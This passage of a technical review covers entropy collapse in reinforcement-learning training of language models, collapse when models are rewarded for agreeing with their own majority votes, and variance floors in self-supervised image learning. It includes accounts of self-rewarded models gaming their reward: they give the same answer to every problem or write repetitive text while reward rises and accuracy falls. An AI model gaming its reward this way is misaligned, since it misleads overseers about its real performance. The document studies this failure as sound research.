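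Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with real rewards, removing one limit at a time, and averaged three runs on four mathematics tests. Without the upper limit, pass@32 rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy stayed at about 38%. Without the lower limit, pass@32 was 50.2% and average accuracy was 35.6%.

Clipping can't be the whole cause of entropy collapse. It has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the policy's probabilities haven't changed yet, and Xu and colleagues found that entropy still collapsed when GRPO made only one update per batch.

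Rounding can also change which limit a token reaches. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16, a low-precision 16-bit format (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*). Near a log-probability of −5, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.03 apart, so the measured ratio of new to old probability moves in steps of about 3%. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues prove that rounding raises this ratio on average, so tokens reach the upper limit too early and the lower one too late, the reverse of DAPO's change. Their counts of clipped tokens showed the same pattern. The average bias is tiny (about 0.01% in this example, if the rounding errors are independent), so the proof explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

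Petrenko and colleagues then kept the log-probabilities at full precision and trained in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. On AppWorld, a test for agents that use tools, these two changes made the entropy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DAPO rise rapidly instead of collapsing. The reward and the algorithm did not change. As Petrenko and colleagues suggest, some published cases of entropy collapse may therefore be partly rounding artefacts.

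The rise in entropy shows that DAPO's fixed limit doesn't control it, so the paper also proposes ADAPO, which adjusts the limit. The permitted increase starts at 28%. It grows by a twentieth when entropy is below its starting value, to a maximum of 32%, and shrinks by a twentieth when entropy is above that value, to a minimum of 20%. ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than DAPO.

### Limits on high-covariance tokens

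Cui and colleagues traced most of the fall in entropy to a small number of tokens. A token's contribution to the covariance is proportional to the deviation of its log-probability from the mean multiplied by the deviation of its advantage from the mean. This product is large and positive for a likely token in a good answer and for a very unlikely token in a bad one. Clip-Cov leaves a few of the tokens with the highest products out of the update. KL-Cov keeps such tokens in but penalises divergence from the old policy on them. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives the settings for KL-Cov as the top 0.02% of tokens and a penalty coefficient of 1.

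The *Recipe* documentation for the training library verl reports that KL-Cov beat GRPO by 2.0 points on average with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. *What Broke & Why* describes an agent-training run in which Clip-Cov limited entropy to a slow decline, from about 0.73 to 0.64, after earlier attempts to control it had failed.

Jin and colleagues compared these remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "Random clipping" drops a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages. The last column shows the average score on a coding test and an instruction-following test, and all scores are percentages.

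| Training | Entropy | Accuracy, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Accuracy, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 |
| Adaptive floor at starting entropy | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 |
| Upper limit of 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 18.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 |
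| Random clipping | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 19.8 |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 19.6 |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 18.7 |

Entropy varies by a factor of 60 across these runs, but accuracy on mathematics varies by only three points. Pass@64 is lower in the runs with the least entropy. On the other tests, plain GRPO did best, and accuracy on the coding test correlated negatively with entropy (−0.89). Random clipping matched Clip-Cov's average accuracy, so choosing tokens by covariance seems to matter less than weakening the positive updates, though Clip-Cov has the better pass@64. The last two rows are consistent with this, since the policy collapses when it learns only from good answers and stays varied when it learns only from bad ones.

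### Rebalancing tokens

Petrenko and colleagues' other method, REPO, changes the advantage to

A − β(log π − mean of log π),

which lowers it for likely tokens and raises it for unlikely ones. In the two-answer policy, the fall in entropy then stops where log(p/(1 − p)) = 1/β. An entropy bonus has its optimum at the same point, and Petrenko and colleagues prove that one version of REPO is equivalent to such a bonus. With β = 0.455 the policy would stop at p = 0.9 and keep getting one answer in ten wrong, so a fixed β has the same drawback as a fixed bonus.

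REPO adds a controller and an estimate that takes less compute because it needs only the sampled token's probability. The tested version, REPO-R, makes β proportional to the size of the advantage. The controller doubles the strength of the correction when entropy is below its starting value, halves it when entropy is above, and can reverse its sign. In the paper's experiments, GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while REPO-R held entropy steady and scored higher. But the paper's best AppWorld result, 79% on the normal tasks and 71% on the harder ones, came from a method with one update per batch, FP16 and no entropy control.

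*STARE* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) explains why a small correction can be enough. At p = 0.9, reinforcing a sampled common answer lowers entropy by 0.040 per unit of advantage and step size, while reinforcing a sampled rare answer raises it by 0.356. The policy samples the common answer nine times as often, so the two effects cancel exactly if both answers have the same advantage. The paper proves that this cancellation holds for any distribution. Collapse comes from the slight imbalance left when advantages and probabilities are correlated, which shrinks as answers get longer under the paper's assumptions.

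STARE is identical to GRPO except that, while average entropy is below 0.3, it multiplies the advantages of some tokens by 1.1. These tokens are the least likely 10% of those with positive advantages. Without the entropy threshold, even a factor of 1.01 slowed the collapse, and a factor of 2 made entropy diverge. With the threshold, any factor from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target. In a run of 5,000 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO's accuracy peaked at around step 1,000, soon after its entropy had collapsed, but STARE's kept rising. STARE averaged 54.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 49.1% for GRPO with dynamic sampling. The gain was 4.6 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

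Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, balances the two directions explicitly. It estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy and adds up the increases, I, and the decreases, D. It then computes

λ = (D − I)/(D + I)

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. If I is 4 and D is 6, λ is 0.2 and both totals become 4.8. In practice λ averaged only about 0.001, which fits Luo and colleagues' claim that the imbalance is slight.

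The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. The first column averages six mathematics tests.

| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@64, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 65.6 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 66.5 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Upper limit of 1.28 | 49.8 | 63.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 64.7 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 65.5 |
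| OPEFO | 52.4 | 68.4 |

OPEFO beat GRPO by 6.9 points, but 4.6 of those points came from updating once per batch with a correspondingly higher learning rate, which left entropy near zero. Balancing accounts for the other 2.3. A constant λ of 0.001 scored 49.8%, no better than leaving the updates unmodified, so any benefit depends on adjusting λ from batch to batch. The entropy bonus produced the highest entropy late in training but the worst pass@64, so the extra variety was evidently in wrong answers.

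### Lost accuracy and lost variety

A policy that always gives the right answer to a problem has zero entropy and nothing left to learn on it. Low entropy is therefore not a failure in itself, and it helps to measure any lost ability separately. Pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, may not show this loss. Suppose one policy always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves them 90% and 10% of the time. Both average a pass@1 of 50%, but with 64 attempts per problem, the first policy still solves only one problem, while the second almost certainly solves both.

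*Not All Entropy Is Equal* trained two Qwen2.5 models with six training methods and measured both quantities on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. It also measured how much of the original effective number of correct methods remained. The table shows results for four of the six training methods as percentages, with the 3-billion-parameter model first and the 7-billion-parameter model second.

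| Training | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Variety of methods kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 / 36.0 | 92.8 / 94.8 | 100 / 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 / 71.8 | 93.0 / 93.0 | 94.2 / 89.6 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 / 73.2 | 93.2 / 94.8 | 99.9 / 96.2 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 / 68.6 | 93.6 / 94.0 | 94.8 / 92.3 |
| GTPO | 61.0 / 71.0 | 85.6 / 89.6 | 83.7 / 85.9 |

GTPO, a variant of GRPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. It still reached 61.0% and 71.0% accuracy at the two model sizes, within three points of GRPO, but it had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes and kept the fewest methods. Even so, it kept more than four fifths of the original variety of methods, more than its near-zero entropy would suggest. Trained models that kept more variety tended to have higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 1.00, though these come from only six and five models with one run each.

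With the larger model, by contrast, Clip-Cov's accuracy collapsed late in training. It stood at 60.8% after 3,600 steps, had dropped to 0.2% only 400 steps later, and never recovered. (The paper's results table lists 72.8% for the earlier checkpoint, but the fall is almost total with either figure.) The answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then, most groups contained only wrong answers and few tokens met Clip-Cov's criterion, so neither the reward nor the safeguard provided a signal that could reverse the failure. With the smaller model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest accuracy on MATH500, 65.4%.

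Low entropy does more harm when training continues. Petrenko and colleagues trained some models on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and others in the reverse order. In both cases, averaged over three runs, the GRPO model did much worse in the second stage than the models that had kept their entropy. A collapsed policy may therefore do well on the first task but be a poor starting point for the next. Its confidence in its answers also becomes less informative. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them, and that penalizing entropy made this worse.

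Huang and colleagues penalise only the loss of variety among right answers, since that is the loss that matters. For each right answer in a group, their conditional KL penalty takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and under the reference model, then subtracts the average of this logarithm over the group's right answers. Training can therefore make all right answers more likely by the same factor, or abandon wrong ones, without penalty. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this preserved the distribution of right answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty did, with consistently higher accuracy. It did not preserve the distribution fully, because answers share the model's parameters and an update to one answer's probability also changes the others.

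## Collapse when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

With verified rewards, a policy whose answers become less varied usually settles on ones that a checker accepts. Some training methods have no checker and take the reward from the policy's own output, on the assumption that the answers a model gives most often or most confidently tend to be right.

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) describes the most common way to reward a model for agreeing with itself. The model samples a group of answers to a problem, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Each sample earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Since this needs no answer key, a model can train on the test problems themselves. Other methods don't use a vote and instead reward the model for giving its own words a high probability, or for low entropy.

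### Why any single answer earns full reward

Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Two of its samples agree with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. This probability would rise to 1 if the policy always gave the right answer or always gave the wrong one. Any policy that always gives the same answer to a given problem therefore maximizes a reward for agreement, whether or not its answers are right.

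Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that a model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the maximum reward by giving the same response to every input. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the example of a model that answers "0" to all mathematics problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text, followed by the same final answer almost regardless of the prompt.

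When a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, the optimal policy has no variety. Training also stalls at that optimum, since GRPO provides no training signal when all the rewards in a group are identical.

Sampling more answers makes the vote more likely to pick the answer the model prefers, even when that answer is wrong. In the 60–40 example, the wrong answer wins the vote 65% of the time with 3 samples, 79% with 15, and about 95% with 63. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training cannot generally detect or correct such a wrong preference without outside supervision.

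In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out how the vote reinforces itself. With a KL penalty of strength β, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e* raised to 1/β. If β = 1 and each round reached its optimum, a majority answer that started at 60% would rise to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. They prove that the policy converges to the initial majority answer, assuming that this answer stays the majority and gains probability at every step. Real training is slower because each update moves the policy only part of the way to that round's optimum.

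They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Five rewards and how they fail

He and colleagues compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems and tuning the settings for each reward separately.

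| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Matching the most frequent answer | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token distributions | Repetitive text |
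| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The formulas explain the failures. If every token has probability 0.9, the product of the token probabilities is 0.35 for a 10-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token answer, so rewarding the product favors shorter answers. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this advantage because both answers then score −0.105. But a model can raise the average to −0.010 by repeating a phrase until each token has probability 0.99. He et al. suggest that averaging would probably reduce the bias toward short answers. Their own trajectory-level reward is such an average, so it would probably lead to repetition instead.

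Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so the model gains less from strange wording. Training with it matched or beat training with an answer key at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports a sharp decline with majority voting in all three Qwen models trained on the MATH dataset.

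Across seven models, those that kept a usable majority reward for longer before collapse also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. Measuring the collapse took 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training and needed no labels.

### Three regimes of exploration

A term that keeps the policy spread out can oppose the vote. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong this term, which they call exploration, has to be. They consider one problem with n possible answers and reward each answer by p, the probability that another sample agrees with it. Exploration pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution with strength c. The adjustable score of answer i then changes at the rate

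pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ),

where S, the sum of all the squared probabilities, is the chance that two samples agree.

Near the uniform policy, an answer with a small lead of ε gains about ε/n from the agreement reward and loses cε to exploration. The uniform policy is therefore stable if c is above 1/n and unstable if c is below it. Now suppose that one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate to zero gives

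c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M).

M(1 − M) is at most ¼, so no such balance exists if c is above n/(4(n − 1)). When c is below that value, the balance is stable if M is more than one half.

For ten answers, the two boundaries are 0.1 and 10/36 (about 0.278). The table uses the formula to show where the leading answer's probability ends up for four values of c.

| Exploration strength c | Starts at 15% | Starts at 30% | Starts at 60% |
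|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When c is below 0.1, only policies committed to one answer are stable, and above 0.278, only the uniform policy is. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting policy. If the leading answer starts at 15% probability, a c of 0.14 is enough to keep it from taking over, but if it starts at 30%, c must be 0.23. Preventing collapse therefore takes a smaller c early in training.

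Above the upper boundary, however, the policy gives all ten answers equally often. This is as uninformative as always giving one answer, so this kind of exploration replaces one degenerate solution with another.

Under exact gradients, the learning rate does not move these boundaries, and the sampling temperature changes only how fast the policy collapses. The boundaries depend heavily on the reward: with groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang put them at 0.0875 and 0.243 for the agreement reward and at 0.363 and 0.766 for majority voting. By their rough comparison, the KL coefficient of 0.001 in *TTRL* is far too small to prevent collapse.

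They checked the upper boundary on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. In all four runs, as they slowly raised c, a collapsed model spread out again at 0.243 or within one evaluation of it.

### A bonus for rare answers

Another exploration method gives each sample a bonus of −c log(N/G), where N is the number of samples in its group of G that share its answer. Whether this works depends on where in GRPO the bonus is added.

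Take a nearly collapsed policy, for which 7 of 8 samples have the leading answer and one differs. The majority reward is 1 for the seven and 0 for the odd one out. The bonus is larger for the odd one by c log 7, or 1.95c. If training adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rare answer comes out ahead when 1.95c is more than 1, which means c > 0.514. For groups of any size, the threshold is

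1/log(G − 1).

Dividing afterwards changes the size of both advantages but not their order.

Now suppose the bonus comes after the division. The standard deviation of seven ones and a zero is 0.33, so the division has already stretched the gap of 1 to 3.02. The bonus then needs a c of at least 1.55 to close it. Policies that are still spread out need somewhat less. Hwang and Hwang calculated these thresholds:

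| Placement of the bonus | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the division | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| After it, spread-out policy, free-form answers | 1.375 | 0.938 | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| After it, nearly collapsed policy | 1.554 | 1.526 | 1.674 | 1.946 |

To prevent collapse, a bonus added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards must therefore be two to three times as large as one added before. To undo a collapse, it must be three times as large with groups of 8 and eight times as large with groups of 64. An entropy bonus or KL penalty in GRPO's loss isn't divided either, so its effective strength changes as the policy concentrates.

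To test this, Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 problems from MATH-500, with groups of 8. They chose the problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong for half of them, and counted a problem as collapsed once 95% of its samples had the same answer. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems collapsed. A bonus of 0.6 added before the division cut this to at most 2%, but the same bonus added after the division left it at 62% to 77%. In further runs, one threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 and the other between 1.2 and 1.8, as predicted.

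| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority voting | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority voting with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The last column shows the accuracy when a separate reward model picks one of 32 answers. The bonus kept right answers among the samples, which raised pass@32, but it removed nearly all of the gain in pass@1. The untrained model was still the best choice for someone who can pick among samples. The selected problems were unfavourable to majority voting, so the losses may be smaller on other problems.

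Exploration also cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for one problem in isolation, a term that treats all answers alike never changes the order of their probabilities, so something else has to favour the right answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), external tools check the sampled answers to keep a popular wrong answer from gaining votes round after round. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) lists related methods, including one that trains a verifier alongside the model. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tracks the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the majority changes to detect trouble on each problem.

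### Why many problems are riskier than few

In the single-letter test, the model ended up giving the same letter for most of the 64 questions. A theory of a single question can explain why the model settles on some answer to it, but not why the model settles on the same answer to most of them.

The number of training problems also matters. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training was stable on sets of up to 128, but on sets of 512 or more, rewards rose while accuracy fell. They think a model can become certain about a few problems through small, local changes, but has to change its general behaviour to become certain about many. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512. A twofold difference is modest, though, and does not by itself explain a sharp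 threshold.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives a threshold from the parameters that problems share. Take N problems with two possible answers, + and −, and let zᵢ be the log-odds of + on problem i. Ding writes

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to one problem, v is common to all, and λ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain number or for short answers. If three samples vote and the probability of + is p, the average push on a problem's log-odds is proportional to

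F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Each problem always pushes v toward the answer that the policy already prefers. Suppose half the problems have log-odds of 0.5 and half have −0.5. Their pushes on v are +0.058 and −0.058, which cancel. If noise raises all the log-odds by 0.1, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.047, so their average is positive and moves v further in the same direction. With log-odds of 2 and −2, the same noise gives +0.076 and −0.084, so training pushes v back. Problems amplify a shared shift when their log-odds are between −1.32 and 1.32, which corresponds to probabilities between 21% and 79%, and damp it outside that range.

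Training makes each problem more confident, which eventually takes it out of the unstable range. But each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives a share from every problem. The more problems there are, the longer they stay uncertain and the longer the shared shift can grow. All problems end up with the same answer if N exceeds roughly

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

Here δ is the size of the initial random shift, *a* is the initial confidence in log-odds, and F* = 0.096 is the largest value of F.

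### Testing the critical number

In Ding's simulations, collapse set in when λ²N ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6. For λ = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5, the logarithm is 0.514, so the critical number N_c should be a little over 500, and the simulations gave 536. Above this threshold, the majority reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing. Doubling λ cut N_c to about 100. Raising the initial confidence to 1.1 increased it to 8,740, and no answers changed when the initial confidence was above 1.32. A sixteenfold change in batch size changed the threshold by only a factor of 2.2.

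The threshold in He et al., between 128 and 512 problems, is of the same order of magnitude as the prediction. This is weak support, because nobody has measured λ in their model, and other values of λ would change the prediction by orders of magnitude.

Ding's test with a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, is better evidence for the cause. The task was to classify whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained the network briefly with labels, then on its own majority votes. One version was built so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the answer. This removed any shared bias toward + or −, and none of 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias to the same network, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. As predicted, an unmodified network collapsed more often when there were more problems and when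 the starting model was less confident.

The formula predicts individual cases less accurately. A simulation calibrated to each initial network predicted the majority outcome correctly in 71% of conditions, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. One network was so confident at the start that, under the theory, a shared shift could hardly grow, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Part of the error is explained by the coupling between problems, which changed a great deal during training in some of the other networks. It changed much less in this one, and Ding did not establish why those 17 runs collapsed. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

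An obvious countermeasure is to reward variety across problems rather than within each one. Ding adds a bonus of β times the entropy of the answers pooled over a batch. The bonus has no effect while + and − are equally common, and it opposes any shift toward one of them. In theory, any β above ½ is enough to prevent collapse, and in the simulations such a bonus did so without lowering accuracy. In all 24 Transformer runs with β of at least ½, the bonus also stopped the network from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network has other shared directions, which raise the log-odds for some problems and lower them for others, and the strongest of these came to dominate. The resulting answers were confident and evenly balanced but unrelated to the sums, so checking their overall variety would not have revealed the failure.

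*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) blocks the gradient on the final answer, so the majority reward changes only the reasoning before it. The paper proves, for its model of training, that this prevents training from converging on one answer for every problem. It describes that convergence as inevitable under ordinary majority voting, whereas in Ding's model it does not happen when the set of problems is small or the answers are confident.

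Basing the reward on the reasoning does not by itself remove the degenerate solution. Zhang and colleagues score an answer by how many of the steps before it point to it rather than to the other sampled answers. On the MATH benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 51.2% with this method and 51.8% with labels. But if all samples have the same answer, the steps have no other answer to point to, so the score is at its maximum. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable reasoning, but this bonus does not require the final answers to differ.

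### Why majority votes often work

Before it collapses, a model trained on its own votes can do nearly as well as one trained on correct answers. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, training on votes about doubled the original model's accuracy at its peak. On two of three training sets, that peak matched training on correct answers. On the third and hardest set, it reached 75% of the final accuracy from training on correct answers.

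These gains are puzzling if a vote can only reinforce what the model already prefers on each problem. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the gains depend on the whole batch. They calculate that a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, because the rest of the batch moves the same parameters. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push in the same direction. Suppose each of 256 problems contributes one unit in a shared correct direction and one unit of error in a random direction. The correct parts add up to 256 units, while the errors mostly cancel and add up to about 16.

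To check this, Wilson and colleagues computed the update from the votes and the update from the answer key on the same samples. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed the same way in all five models they tested, with a cosine of 1 within the margin of error. They then corrupted the answer key, either at random or by a rule that reversed the verdict on the longest correct and the shortest incorrect answers.

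| Share of verdicts reversed | Cosine, random errors | Cosine, errors by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from the noise correction. If each verdict is wrong at random with probability ε, the expected update only shrinks, to 1 − 2ε times the correct one, but systematic errors can reverse it.

The updates can even correct wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. A 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Similarly, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems, almost none of which had a correct majority, and still improved accuracy on two competitions. But both experiments used Qwen models, which improve even with rewards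 unrelated to correctness, so some of the gain may not come from the votes.

The final models differed even though the updates matched at each step. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with the answer key. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers had risen by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 points with the answer key. With votes, the model mostly learned to give its majority answer more reliably.

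The starting model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models improved with such rewards in mathematics and science, where they had extensive pretraining, while Llama models did not. Models were more likely to improve if their reasoning steps supported their final answers, while the diversity of their answers alone was a poor predictor. After training on written-out reasoning and more mathematical text, a Llama model also improved.

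Wilson and colleagues' results are compatible with a later collapse. They found that the errors at different steps were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03, but a random reward gave only 0.001. The errors therefore share a small component across steps, and in Ding's model a small shared shift is enough to start a collapse.

The two accounts lead to different advice about data. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, so that errors do not accumulate on the same ones. Ding's formula and the experiments by He and colleagues support using small sets, which let a model become certain of each answer before a shared shift can grow. Wilson and colleagues' runs were too short to show which advice is right, since collapse can take hundreds of steps. Early stopping is compatible with either approach. Shafayat and colleagues choose the stopping point with a small validation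 set, which requires some of the labels the method was meant to avoid.

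## Which penalties and constraints keep a quantity above zero

Early stopping only ends training before the model reaches the collapsed solution. Other methods change the objective or the model so that the collapsed solution no longer has the lowest loss, or so that the updates lead away from it. The cleanest tests of such changes come from self-supervised representation learning, which trains an encoder to turn images into embeddings (lists of numbers) without labels. The training often matches two views of one image, as in the one-number model. Researchers can change one term of the loss at a time, then train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output to measure how much information is left.

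### A floor on the standard deviation

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, put an explicit floor under the spread of the embeddings. Their loss has three terms. The first is the squared distance between the embeddings of the two views. The second takes each coordinate of the embedding, computes its variance over a batch of images, and charges

max(0, 1 − √(Var + ε)), with ε = 0.0001.

The penalty is 0.99 for a constant coordinate and zero for one with a standard deviation of 1. The third term penalises correlations between coordinates. Without it, every coordinate could copy the same feature and still meet its minimum standard deviation, but the whole embedding would hold only one number's worth of information.

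With these terms, a linear classifier reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. BYOL, which relies on a predictor and a stop-gradient, reached 74.3%.

Bardes and colleagues write that the floor must be on the standard deviation. A floor on the variance, they argue, loses its gradient as the embeddings shrink, and the embeddings then collapse. The one-number model shows when this is true. Take d² = 0.04, so that the matching loss is 0.04w², and suppose the inputs have a variance of 1, so that the output has a variance of w². With a floor on the variance, the loss is

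0.04w² + μ max(0, 1 − w²).

For w between 0 and 1, this equals μ + (0.04 − μ)w². If μ is below 0.04, the loss rises with w, so the minimum is at w = 0. If μ is above 0.04, the minimum is at w = 1. The push from the floor and the pull from the matching loss fade in the same proportion as w shrinks, so which is stronger depends only on μ.

With a floor on the standard deviation, the loss is

0.04w² + μ max(0, 1 − √(w² + 0.0001)).

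The push on w now stays close to μ until w is down to a few hundredths, while the pull, 0.08w, keeps shrinking. A weak floor's push can therefore be smaller than the pull at w = 0.5 but larger at w = 0.1. The push becomes proportional to w, at 100μw, only when w is well below √ε = 0.01. Zero is then the minimum only if 100μ < 0.08, or μ < 0.0008, which is fifty times lower than the other threshold.

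Avoiding zero is not the same as reaching the floor, though. Push and pull balance where √(w² + ε) = μ/0.08, which can be far below the target of 1:

| Weight μ | Best w, floor on variance | Best w, floor on standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

At μ = 0.05, the floor on the variance holds w at its target and the floor on the standard deviation does not.

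### The experiment of October 2026

Dizayee compared the two floors in real networks. Each run trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The runs differed only in the type of floor, its weight and the random seed, with three seeds for each setting. The table gives the mean accuracy of the linear classifier in per cent. Collapsed runs ended with accuracies between 16% and 23%, compared with 10% for guessing.

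| Weight of the floor | Floor on variance | Floor on standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | – | collapsed |
| 0.01 | – | 76.6 |
| 0.1 | collapsed | 82.9 |
| 0.3 | collapsed | 88.2 |
| 0.35 | collapsed | – |
| 0.4 | 84.8 | – |
| 0.5 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| 1 (default) | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| 100 | diverged | diverged |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 35 to 130, a range that includes the factor of 50 from the one-number model. At the default weight, floors on the variance and the standard deviation work equally well. The claim in *VICReg* is therefore too strong, since a floor on the variance can work well. Using the standard deviation provides a safety margin, which matters when the right weight isn't known in advance.

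The model also predicts that the lower threshold rises with √ε. When Dizayee raised ε to 0.01, which makes √ε ten times larger, the threshold rose about tenfold, to between 0.05 and 0.1. This check used a single seed. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, both thresholds were in about the same places as before, though the floor on the standard deviation did half a point better at the default weight.

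Runs just above a threshold looked collapsed for a long time. Learning first showed around epoch 35 with a weight of 0.4 on the variance floor, and around epoch 50 with a weight of 0.01 on the standard deviation floor. Judging these runs at epoch 20 would have meant rejecting settings that work. The one-number model behaves similarly. Under the variance floor, w near zero grows at a rate proportional to μ − 0.04, so it escapes slowly when μ is only slightly above 0.04.

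### When a soft penalty rules out collapse

A penalty with a finite weight only makes collapse more expensive. Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, a paper on robot control, states the resulting condition as a proposition. Suppose the floor has weight λ and target γ. A constant encoder, paired with a predictor that outputs the same constant, has no prediction error and pays only for the floor, which comes to

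λ(γ − √ε).

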